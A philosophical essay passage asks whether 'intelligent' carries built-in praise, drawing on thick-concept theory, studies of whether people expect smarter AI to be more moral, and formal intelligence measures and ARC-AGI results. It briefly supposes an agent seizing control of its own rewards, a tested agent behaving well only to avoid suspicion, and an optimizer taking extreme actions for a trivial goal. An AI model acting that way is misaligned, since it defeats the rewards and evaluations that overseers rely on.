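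Their analysis of justice can be adapted to "intelligent". "Ann is intelligent" might mean that Ann is good in a way, and that she has some unspecified mental abilities that make anyone who has them good in that way. The praise and the description are then separate parts of the definition. But to find out which abilities count, we would still have to ask which ones are good to have, so values can still affect which abilities are selected, even after the praise is separated out.

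Brent Kyle treats thick concepts as thin ones with something added. He suggests, for example, that "kind" means roughly "good to someone as an end". On this model, "intelligent" might mean "good at thinking". That seems closer to ordinary usage than "good in a way", because being good at something, such as picking pockets, isn't always good.

### McDowell's argument

Williams and Hilary Putnam held that a thick concept is a fusion of evaluation and description that nobody can take apart. Philosophers who share this view often rely on an argument by John McDowell, which goes as follows:

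1. Suppose that a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation, and that the description alone settles what the concept applies to.
2. Then an outsider who grasped only the description could work out what insiders would apply the word to, including in new cases, without understanding why they care about it.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So the concept does not consist of an evaluation plus a description that settles by itself what the concept applies to.

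An outsider who can make no sense of the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" could memorize a list of the people whom insiders call chaste. But if a widow remarried, he would have no idea whether the word still applied to her. Williams thought that even an anthropologist has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of such a word to use it correctly.

Shapelessness is supposed to explain why the outsider fails. It is the claim that the things a thick term applies to share no pattern that anyone could identify without evaluating them. Kicking a dog, reading out a private letter and leaving one child out of a party can all be cruel, but they look nothing alike. All three cause suffering, but so does a hard training session, and we have to decide whether that suffering was worth it before we call the coach cruel.

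The claim that cruelty is shapeless is stronger than the claim that nobody can define "cruel" in neutral words. People could not learn that water is H<sub>2</sub>O by thinking about the meaning of "water", but chemists discovered it. If cruelty is shapeless, there is no hidden pattern of this kind to discover.

"Intelligent" seems much less shapeless than "cruel". A researcher can find the correlations behind g without admiring any of the abilities involved. A clerk who thought cleverness was a curse could mark the tests and rank the children in largely the same order as a teacher who admired the ones at the top, although some of this agreement would be built into the test, as it was with Binet's.

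The clerk would do worse in a fishing village where people call good navigators brilliant, at least until he learned that the villagers prize navigation. But he could learn this by asking them, without coming to prize it himself. McDowell could reply that the clerk would then understand the evaluative point of the word, which is all McDowell's argument requires. If so, the argument shows that someone who uses "intelligent" correctly must know what other speakers value. It leaves open whether he must value it too, and whether a machine without human values could use the word as well as the clerk does.

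Even if McDowell is right about the outsider, thick concepts may still be separable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his argument rules out only the view that the description alone settles what the word applies to, and Elstein and Hurka don't hold that view. They agree that an outsider could not work out which distributions insiders call just, because he would not know which features insiders think make a distribution good. But they define "just" with separate evaluative and descriptive parts.

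People who believe in inseparability also have to explain how a meaning can be both evaluative and descriptive if it has no parts. Jonathan Dancy answers that understanding an evaluative concept requires more than being able to tell when it applies. We can understand "water" just by being able to recognize water, but to understand "courageous" we also need to know what kinds of difference courage can make to what people should do. "Intelligent" probably isn't evaluative in this sense, because a child who can reliably tell which of her classmates are intelligent, but has never wondered why it matters, seems to understand the word.

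### Praise that comes from how people use the word

Most philosophers in this dispute assume that a thick word's evaluation is part of its meaning. Pekka Väyrynen argues that it usually comes from how people use the word. Speakers often convey more than their words mean. If someone invites Ben to a party and he answers that he has to work, he suggests that he won't come. But he could add, without contradicting himself, that he will come after all.

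Väyrynen thinks the evaluation in a thick word is harder to take back than Ben's suggestion. He compares it to information that a speaker takes for granted. Someone who calls a show lewd is usually mainly describing the show. Disapproval of lewd shows is in the background because most people who use the word disapprove of them, and everybody knows this. It becomes the topic only if somebody challenges it. The same facts about usage could explain why "lewd" seems more closely tied to evaluation than "athletic" or "chocolatey", descriptive words that people often use as praise.

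"Intelligent" could be like "athletic", only used as praise more often. Where skill with words and numbers leads to good jobs, people will hear "intelligent" as a compliment even if its meaning is purely descriptive. Cave's history of the concept gives this some support. If Christian Europe valued piety more than intelligence for many centuries, the praise in the word may have changed more than the description.

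If Väyrynen is right, the praise is separable from the meaning of "intelligent", just as disapproval is from the meaning of "lewd", and no definition needs to include it. Felka and Franzén argue in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents* that several features of thick terms count against views like this, which treat the evaluation as secondary, although it may be secondary in slurs. Another difficulty is that if the evaluation comes only from use, we should be able to say what description is left without it, and for most thick words nobody can. "Intelligent" is an easier case, since "learns quickly and solves unfamiliar problems" is a fair start, though people would argue about what to add.

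### Testing "intelligent"

To find out whether something is part of a word's meaning, linguists can check whether a speaker can take it back without contradicting herself, or whether it survives when the word occurs in a denial or a question. The table applies these tests to "intelligent", a standard thick word and a word that isn't thick. The judgments are intuitive, and some readers will hear the sentences differently.

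| Test | "Tall" | "Courageous" | "Intelligent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She is …, but I don't mean that this is good in any way" | Fine | Odd | Slightly odd |
| "She is …, and the worse for it" | Fine | Fine in some contexts | Fine in some contexts |
| "Is she …?" suggests that the speaker values the quality | No | Usually | Often |
| "She isn't …" sounds like a criticism | Rarely | Often | Usually |
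| Some people object to the word itself | No | Rarely | Yes |

The brilliant poisoner can be called "intelligent, and the worse for it", because she would have killed fewer people if she were less intelligent. But this doesn't show that "intelligent" is free of praise. "Courageous" is a term of praise, and a suicide bomber may be courageous and the worse for it. Both descriptions deny only that the quality makes the person better overall, and it could still be good in some way.

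A stricter test is to deny that intelligence is good in any way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people find such denials odd when they involve thick words. Less direct wording often sounds better. "Whether or not it's a good thing, Ann is intelligent" sounds natural, and Väyrynen uses similar sentences about chastity as evidence that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning.

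A speaker who calls Ann intelligent cannot then deny that she thinks well. "Ann is intelligent, but I don't mean that she is good at thinking" is a contradiction on any ordinary reading. "Intelligent" therefore seems to include a standard of performance, as it would on Kyle's model. But calling someone good at something does not imply that it is worth doing, and the poisoner easily meets the standard. We can drop our approval and still apply the standard. If every standard of performance were a value, "fast reader" and "accurate thermometer" would be evaluative too.

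Denials and questions give a less clear result. People who see nothing good in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". They also tend to avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither implies that she is chaste. If the praise were part of what people assert when they call someone chaste, it should disappear from these sentences. The fact that it remains counts in favour of Väyrynen's view.

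Whether "intelligent" expresses praise depends on the context. Someone who asks "Is the new manager intelligent?" probably hopes so, but a detective who asks "Is the kidnapper intelligent?" would be glad to hear that he isn't. The detective is using the word to describe an ability without praising it, as one might use "athletic".

"Ann isn't intelligent" is nearly always an insult, but perhaps for a different reason. Kyle points out that when we say someone isn't happy, people usually take us to mean she is unhappy, although we have said only that she lacks happiness. Similarly, people who hear that Ann isn't intelligent will probably take it to mean she is stupid, although she may be about average.

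People object to "intelligent" for different reasons than they object to words like "chaste" and "blasphemous". An atheist may avoid "blasphemous" because she rejects the values behind it, even though she knows exactly what believers apply it to. A psychologist who thinks people have many unrelated mental abilities may object to the description in "intelligent", because she doubts that the word describes any one thing. Others object to the praise, because of how people have used the word to rank one another.

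Williams thought that people who reflect on a traditional thick concept may lose it. They might instead keep the concept and drop its evaluation, which seems more likely with intelligence. If Ann's brother comes to believe that kindness matters far more than cleverness, he will still know who is clever.

The phrase "evil genius" is immediately clear, while "evil saint" needs explaining. If having good goals were part of what "genius" means, "evil genius" would be just as puzzling. But this does not show that "genius" is free of praise, because "brave villain" is equally natural, and "brave" is as thick as "courageous". When we call someone an "evil genius" or a "brave villain", we admire one quality in a person we condemn overall.

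### Experiments on thick words

For most of this debate, philosophers relied on their own intuitions about what sounds contradictory. *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021) instead surveyed 868 people and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round. Participants read a sentence in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back, for example by calling Amy rude and adding that she wasn't saying anything negative about Amy. They then rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

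Willemsen and Reuter tested six positive and six negative words, and compared them with two other kinds of sentence. In one kind, the speaker denied something that followed from the meaning of her words, such as that a couch is a piece of furniture. In the other, she denied something she had only suggested. Saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies, for instance, suggests that she left some.

| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
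|---|---|
| Something that followed from the meaning ("couch") | 7.33 |
| Criticism of rude, cruel or similar behaviour | 7.29 |
| Praise for friendly, honest or similar behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise for courageous behaviour | 5.38 |
| Something usually suggested by the words ("some") | 3.04 |
| Something suggested only in a particular context | 2.70 |

The ratings for thick words were much closer to those for "couch" than to those for "some". Willemsen and Reuter conclude that this favours the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. But the results count only against the view that the evaluation is a suggestion like the one about the cookies. Väyrynen could accept these ratings, because the kind of background information he describes is also hard to take back directly.

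Praise was easier to take back than criticism, perhaps because it is easier to imagine someone who is too honest than someone whose cruelty is a good thing. Willemsen and Reuter find this explanation powerful, but they note that praise was also easier to take back when the words described a person's character, and it is hard to see how an honest character could be bad. They also suggest that people may be less willing to let a speaker take back criticism because criticism can damage someone's reputation.

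Whatever the explanation, participants' ratings for courageous behaviour varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3 points on the nine-point scale, so many participants must have found little or no contradiction. Philosophers who say that the praise in "courageous" obviously can, or obviously can't, be separated from the description are describing how only some speakers use the word.

The thick words Willemsen and Reuter tested were all ethical, and "intelligent" was not among them. *Thickness is more than affective valence*, a 2026 paper in *Cognitive Science*, gives "smart" as an example of a thick term. It compares thick words in English, Dutch and Italian with descriptive words that are equally pleasant or unpleasant. The two groups behaved differently, so a thick word is more than a description with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached. The paper reports no reliable difference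 between moral, epistemic and aesthetic thick words, which makes it more reasonable to apply results about "courageous" to "smart". It also reports no reliable difference between positive and negative words, so the difference Willemsen and Reuter found between them may not be general.

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, looked for thick words in a large collection of American English. They expected people to put "truly" and "really" before evaluative adjectives more often than before descriptive ones. For each of 45 adjectives, they calculated the share of its uses that were preceded by "truly" and divided it by the average share for all 45. They did the same for "really" and averaged the two results, so a typical adjective on their list scores about 1.

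"Courageous" scored 2.02. In every thousand uses of the word, people wrote "truly courageous" 2.74 times, more than three times the average rate for "truly", and "really courageous" 4.22 times, slightly below the average for "really". "Tall" scored only 0.31, although people often write "very tall". "Intelligent" was not on the list, but "stupid" scored 1.63 and "wise" 0.89, so words for being good or bad at thinking look more like "courageous" than like "tall".

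This is only modest evidence. The method sorted about 91% of the adjectives correctly, but it classified "loud" as evaluative and "cruel" as not evaluative. "Stupid" may also be a poor guide to "intelligent", because it is a much harsher word than "unintelligent".

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Even if "intelligent" doesn't mean "good", people may infer that something intelligent is good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In four pilot studies, people who read about AI that was, or would become, more intelligent expected it to be more moral too. The main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In Study 1a, each participant read that experts had found either OmegaAI or Tom to be extremely high or very low in intelligence. Participants rated both the AI and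 the man as more moral when the description said they were highly intelligent.

A machine could know what people consider wrong without caring about it, so Myers and Everett asked about knowledge and motives separately in the next three studies. For moral competence, participants rated how well the agent (Tom or OmegaAI) could understand moral norms, predict when its actions would have good or bad outcomes, and explain why they were right or wrong. For moral motivation, they rated how concerned the agent was to avoid harm, how motivated it was to help others, and how fair it was.

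These studies also defined intelligence in nearly the same way as Bostrom. Participants read that it meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards.

Study 2a compared people who read about high intelligence with people who read about low intelligence. High intelligence had a very large effect on ratings of moral competence (partial eta squared 0.50) and a large effect on ratings of moral motivation (0.16). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, after removing the variation due to other factors.

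In Study 2b, participants gave ratings before and after reading about a breakthrough that made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom (Cohen's d = 0.56) and 1.75 for OmegaAI (d = 1.07). Cohen's d is the average change divided by how much the changes vary between people.

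Participants in Study 3 rated how much the breakthrough would change each quality, from drastically reduced to drastically increased. They expected moral motivation to increase (d = 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for the human) and moral competence to increase more (d = 1.25 for both). They also expected the AI to become more trustworthy (d = 0.78), and those who expected a bigger increase in moral motivation tended to expect a bigger increase in trustworthiness. But they expected the AI to become more dangerous too (d = 0.46), so they did not think a cleverer machine would be better in every way.

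The results are strong evidence that people resist the orthogonality thesis when they think about particular agents, but it is less clear why. In Studies 2b and 3, OmegaAI begins with very low intelligence. An AI that can hardly pursue any goal is unlikely to be motivated to help anyone, so some participants may have thought it was acquiring motives for the first time. That would also explain why the increase in Study 2b was larger for the AI, since people assume that even a very unintelligent man has moral feelings. Myers and Everett similarly suggest that people see morality as natural in humans but as a product of computing power in machines.

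Some participants may also have ignored the definition. They still read the word "intelligence" repeatedly, and its usual associations are hard to ignore. Researchers could test this by repeating the studies with Armstrong's preferred word, "efficiency". If people expected a very efficient machine to care about others as much as a very intelligent one, the inference would not depend on the word "intelligence".

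A simple halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others, probably doesn't fully explain why people link intelligence with morality. Myers and Everett point out that a halo should affect all ratings about equally. But intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation, and in Study 1b an increase in morality raised ratings of intelligence more than an increase in intelligence raised ratings of morality.

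### An inference or part of the meaning

None of this shows that moral motivation is part of what "intelligent" means. People who hear that a man is Dutch may expect him to be tall, but "Dutch" doesn't mean "tall", and nobody contradicts herself by mentioning a short Dutchman. If good motives were part of the meaning of "intelligent", then "intelligent but ruthless" should sound contradictory, like "a widow who never married", and it doesn't. The definition that participants in these studies read also left the goal open, so they added the good motives themselves.

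Myers and Everett describe both intelligence and morality as thick concepts, and suggest that parts of morality depend on parts of intelligence. This helps explain the results for moral competence, because a machine needs some intelligence to understand a moral norm, but it doesn't explain the results for motivation. "Intelligent" could be as thick as "courageous" and still imply nothing about whether someone cares about other people, just as "courageous" implies nothing about whether someone is honest.

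In some cultures, though, the connection may be closer. *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko et al., 2001) describes four terms that people in a Kenyan village used to talk about intelligence. *Rieko* covers knowledge and skills, *luoro* respect, *winjo* an understanding of how to handle real-life problems, and *paro* initiative. Respect partly concerns how someone tends to treat other people. If it is part of intelligence for the Luo, a brilliant but contemptuous person lacks part of what they mean by intelligence.

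But the Luo have separate words for these qualities, which suggests that they can at least describe someone with a great deal of *rieko* and very little *luoro* (respect). We could say that their concept of intelligence includes respect, or that they value four qualities in a person and *rieko* is the closest to what English speakers call intelligence. The choice of translation does not affect whether such a person could exist.

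Researchers have to study intelligent people to find out whether they are morally better. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports on two studies in which people with higher cognitive ability tended to endorse moral values less strongly. This is weak evidence about how intelligent people act, since someone can endorse moral values less strongly on a questionnaire without behaving badly. But even readers surprised by the result can understand it, which they could not do if "intelligent" already meant "morally good".

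## Whether formal definitions of intelligence contain values

Myers and Everett found that people who read about a more intelligent machine expect it to have better motives. A mathematical definition of intelligence creates no such expectation, but whoever writes one still has to make choices that the mathematics does not settle. This applies to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as a weighted sum of rewards, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who starts from a count of bits, and to François Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system learns.

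### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many experts' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they described the interaction between agent and environment as an exchange of signals. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment.

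They define an agent's universal intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of environments in the sum. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
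- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. Agents score higher for doing well across many environments than for excelling at one task. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher. AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's thought experiment, gets the highest score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

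Legg and Hutter call their measure objective, and they tried to remove choices from it, including the choice of how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round during 80 rounds of experimenting and then 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it is behind by about 900 to 936. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count, and researchers usually settle this by choosing a discount rate. Legg and Hutter instead limit the total reward in every environment to 1, so that each environment has its own schedule of rewards. The measure still isn't neutral about patience, because how much patience improves an agent's score depends on which environments get the most weight.

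The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then 58. Because simple environments weigh more, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average. Legg and Hutter call this way of thinking rational, which is a judgement about how agents ought to reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) praises their definition as a conscientious effort but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor.

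### The reference machine

A program's length depends on its language. A task may take one line in a language with a built-in command for it and a hundred lines in another. So K has no definite value until someone picks a reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer to run the programs. The choice hardly matters for many purposes, because any such machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program. Changing machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, however complicated the object being described.

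But adding to K shrinks the weight, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Different environments can gain or lose different numbers of bits, which is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents earn these rewards in them:

| | A | B | C | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5875 | 0.2875 |
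| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.625 |

On a machine where A, B and C have programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, Agent 1 scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.5875 and easily beats Agent 2. On a machine where the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits, Agent 2 wins by an even larger margin, although both agents behave as before and earn the same rewards.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large without some restriction on the machine.

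Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to zero under some weightings of environments. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first move leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first move leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment gets 99% of the total weight and all the others share the remaining 1%, AIXI scores at most 0.01. Any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any rule a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some choice of machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

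Accepting only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short translation program would not exclude all such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter construct one that needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, yet makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule for as long as AIXI expects that rule to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The test also requires us to have already chosen the ordinary machine. In 2010 a researcher tried to identify natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution.

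No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, but a ranking by universal intelligence always depends on the weights given to environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because there is always an environment where the apparently worse agent's choices earn more reward. So if two agents' expected rewards differ in any environment, some weights put one agent ahead and other weights put the other ahead.

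These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their main constructions unnatural. Legg and Hutter report that the ranking of the simple learners they compared changed little across natural choices of machine. But nobody has managed to define "natural" precisely.

### Whose goal earns the reward

Whoever defines the environment also decides what earns a reward, and the agent may have a different goal. Leike and Hutter describe an extreme case, a "twin sister" of AIXI that plans just as well but tries to minimize its reward. It gets the lowest score of any agent, although scoring that low is as hard as scoring the highest.

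The same problem arises if the brilliant poisoner works in a hospital where a tester rewards her for every patient who recovers. She knows as much as the best doctor on the ward, but her patients die, so she scores badly. If she realized she was being tested, she might cure them all to avoid suspicion, and score very well. The score doesn't separate what she can do from what she chooses to do in either case. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and adds in a footnote that an intelligent agent succeeds at a task when it is motivated to, a condition the hospital test lacks.

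An agent's goals therefore affect its universal intelligence. This does little to support the claim that having certain goals is part of being intelligent, because the equation does not favour decent goals. E includes environments that reward cures, poisonings and paperclips, and the equation weights them only by their complexity. To score well, an agent has to pursue whatever goal each environment rewards.

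If we scored each agent by its own goal instead, the poisoner would score perfectly for killing patients, and AIXI's twin would do so for getting low rewards. But then any agent would score perfectly if its goal were to do whatever it does. A stone whose goal was to stay wherever it lay would never fail. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, in which an agent controls its own rewards and gives itself the maximum forever. They say this would make their framework meaningless, and compare the agent to a person taking drugs.

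Guan concludes in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* that an agent's ends must lie outside the agent. If an agent could bring about its end directly, it would have no reason to compare the actions that might achieve it. This requirement excludes the contented stone, but it is slightly too strict. A dancer may want only to dance well, and she can fail at that goal even though it concerns only her own movements.

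### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to score agents by their own goals. It represents a goal as a ranking of all the possible outcomes. To score an agent, we count the outcomes that it ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and divide by the total number. The smaller this fraction, the harder the target was to hit by chance. The agent's optimization power in bits is the number of times we would have to halve 1 to get the fraction:

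optimization power = log<sub>2</sub>(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If an agent achieves the best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, its optimization power is 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. If it only achieves an outcome in the better half, its power is 1 bit.

The contented stone is still a problem, because it could lie in a great many places and is always exactly where it "wants" to be. Yudkowsky answers that we should credit something with a goal only if doing so improves our predictions by more than enough to offset the length of the goal's description. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't help us predict how it will land. This seems right, though the length of a goal's description depends on the language we use, just as K does.

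The number of bits also depends on how we weight the outcomes. Suppose an agent wants ten light switches on, and turns them all on. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so if we count all the settings equally, the agent has exerted 10 bits. If each switch would independently have been on three times out of four anyway, all ten would have been on about 5.6% of the time without the agent, so it has exerted only about 4.2 bits. We could also describe each outcome by how many switches are on, which gives eleven outcomes, from none to ten. If we count those equally, the agent has exerted about 3.5 bits.

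A good reason to prefer 4.2 bits is that it reflects how often the switches would have been on anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accounts for this with a "default distribution", the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Someone still has to decide what counts as doing nothing, but engineers routinely make such decisions without moral reflection.

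The ranking of outcomes matters even more. If we use the ranking of someone who wants the lights off, turning on all ten is the worst possible result and counts as 0 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky avoids the conflict between rankings by using the agent's own, which nobody else has to approve of.

However, some goals make it impossible to score highly. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI could vaporize the coin, then build a Dyson sphere to power a search of the universe in case it had been tricked and the coin still existed, and it would still exert only about 1 bit of optimization power. Another commenter imagines that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, but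 nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits of optimization in a single domain. This excludes an agent that can do only one thing. But to apply the definition, someone has to decide which domains to include and which resources an efficient agent should use sparingly.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI tests

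Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this standard, a program that needs millions of games to become good at chess may be less intelligent than a child who learns to play decently in a few weeks, even if the program always beats her.

Legg and Hutter reject the idea that efficiency is part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They are right about the rat, but Chollet is mainly concerned with efficiency in learning. Most of us think a pupil who needs one example is brighter than one who needs fifty. Faster learning also raises an agent's score somewhat on Legg and Hutter's measure, since the agent starts earning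 rewards sooner.

To apply Chollet's definition, someone has to choose the tasks and decide what knowledge to take for granted. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles on coloured grids and assume only "core knowledge", such as the fact that objects persist and can be counted. The foundation that runs the tests checks their difficulty on human volunteers, who can solve every game in the newest version. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the tests measure how far AI still is from being able to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. People therefore provide both the standard of efficiency and the list of skills, which leaves out abilities such as a bat's echolocation.

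AI systems now do very well on these tests. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few examples of one grid changing into another and must apply the same change to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private test in this year's competition. The best reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. The teams worked without internet access and on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors and twelve hours of computing, and attributes its success to many complementary choices in design and training.

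ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The winner of that competition scored 72.56%, but the largest commercial models do better, and GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100%.

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on its harness, the software that shows it the game and stores its notes. In September 2026 ARC Prize published results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects. ARC Prize calls the other a provider adapter. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

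| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the near-perfect result. This overstates the harness's role, because the same harness would not help a model that couldn't work out the rules of the games. Barack and Jaegle's account describes such cases better. They argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools and language. On their view, the two columns describe two different systems that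 contain the same model.

ARC Prize also has to decide what kind of efficiency to measure. Astra is more efficient than people if we count moves, since it used fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the model had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People might well be more efficient if we counted dollars or words read. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* does plot cost against performance, because it treats efficiency as part of "true intelligence".

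### When a parameter is a value

According to Guan, anyone who defines intelligence by performance may have to specify which environments to use, which features of the agent to consider, and how well the agent must perform. If Guan is right, every such definition has free parameters. But a definition can have free parameters without containing values, as two familiar measures show.

The zero of a temperature scale is a free parameter. Moving it changes every reading, but not which of two rooms is warmer or by how many degrees. By contrast, the United Nations' Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income, and changing these weights can change which of two countries ranks higher if people live longer in one and earn more in the other. We could not find the correct weights by measurement, because we would have to decide how much a longer life matters compared with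 a higher income.

It helps to ask whether changing each parameter can change which agent ranks higher, and what kind of reason could justify one setting over another.

| Choice | Can it change who comes out ahead? | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference machine (Legg and Hutter) | Yes | Mathematical simplicity, though no argument has succeeded |
| More weight for simple environments (Legg and Hutter) | Yes | A view about good reasoning |
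| What earns a reward (Legg and Hutter) | Yes | Generality, since they include every computable reward |
| Weighting of outcomes (Yudkowsky) | Only between agents with different problems or goals | Facts about what would have happened otherwise |
| Ranking of outcomes (Yudkowsky) | Yes | The agent's own goal |
| Tasks and assumed knowledge (Chollet) | Yes | An interest in how machines compare with people |
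| Which resources count (Chollet) | Yes | The purpose of the test |

Of the choices in the definition, the weighting of outcomes is the most like the choice of where to put zero on a thermometer. If two agents have the same goal and face the same problem, the one that achieves the better outcome never gets fewer bits, whatever the weighting. The weighting can matter when the problems differ. Turning on ten switches scores 10 bits if all settings are weighted equally, but only 4.2 bits if most of the switches would have been on anyway. An agent that hits a 1-in-64 target scores 6 bits, so which agent scores higher depends on the weighting. We can settle that comparison by finding out how likely the switches were to be on anyway, which doesn't require knowing anyone's values.

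Unlike the choice of a thermometer's zero, the choice of reference machine can reverse rankings. But it also differs from the choice of weights in the development index, because people who propose a machine argue that it is mathematically simple and do not claim that it reflects what matters in life. When Leike and Hutter call universal intelligence subjective, they mean that it depends on an arbitrary choice. That is a serious fault in a definition, but it does not make the definition evaluative, because an arbitrary choice need not express anyone's values.

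People could still use the reference machine to express their values. Someone who valued surgery above everything else could choose a machine on which operating theatres had very short programs. Values could also enter a practical test without anyone intending it. Such a test would have to use a sample of environments, because nobody can compute K. Legg and Hutter suggest generating the environments at random, but most random programs have little to do with anything people care about. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether humans would score much better than some learning algorithms. A tester who wanted more useful results would probably choose environments by hand, and the weights would then work much like those in the development index.

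The preference for simplicity is the best candidate for a value in the equation. It is a standard for good reasoning, and anyone who thinks "gullible" is a thick concept should probably accept that such standards are evaluative. But it applies to beliefs rather than goals. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" For twelve rounds, he gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. On the thirteenth, you have worked out the pattern and say yes, and he shoots you. Someone who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter think yes was still the more intelligent answer. We can agree, and even admire the reasoning, without having any view about whether money is worth wanting.

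Chollet's choice of tasks is the closest to the development index, because it depends on what the testers want to know. It may also have moral consequences. Suppose a law restricted every AI system that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-3. The choice of harness would then determine whether the law applied to GPT-6 Astra, and no experiment could show which harness the law ought to use. Legislators would have to decide what they were worried about. If it was what people could do with the model in practice, they would have good reason to choose the harness with which it performed best.

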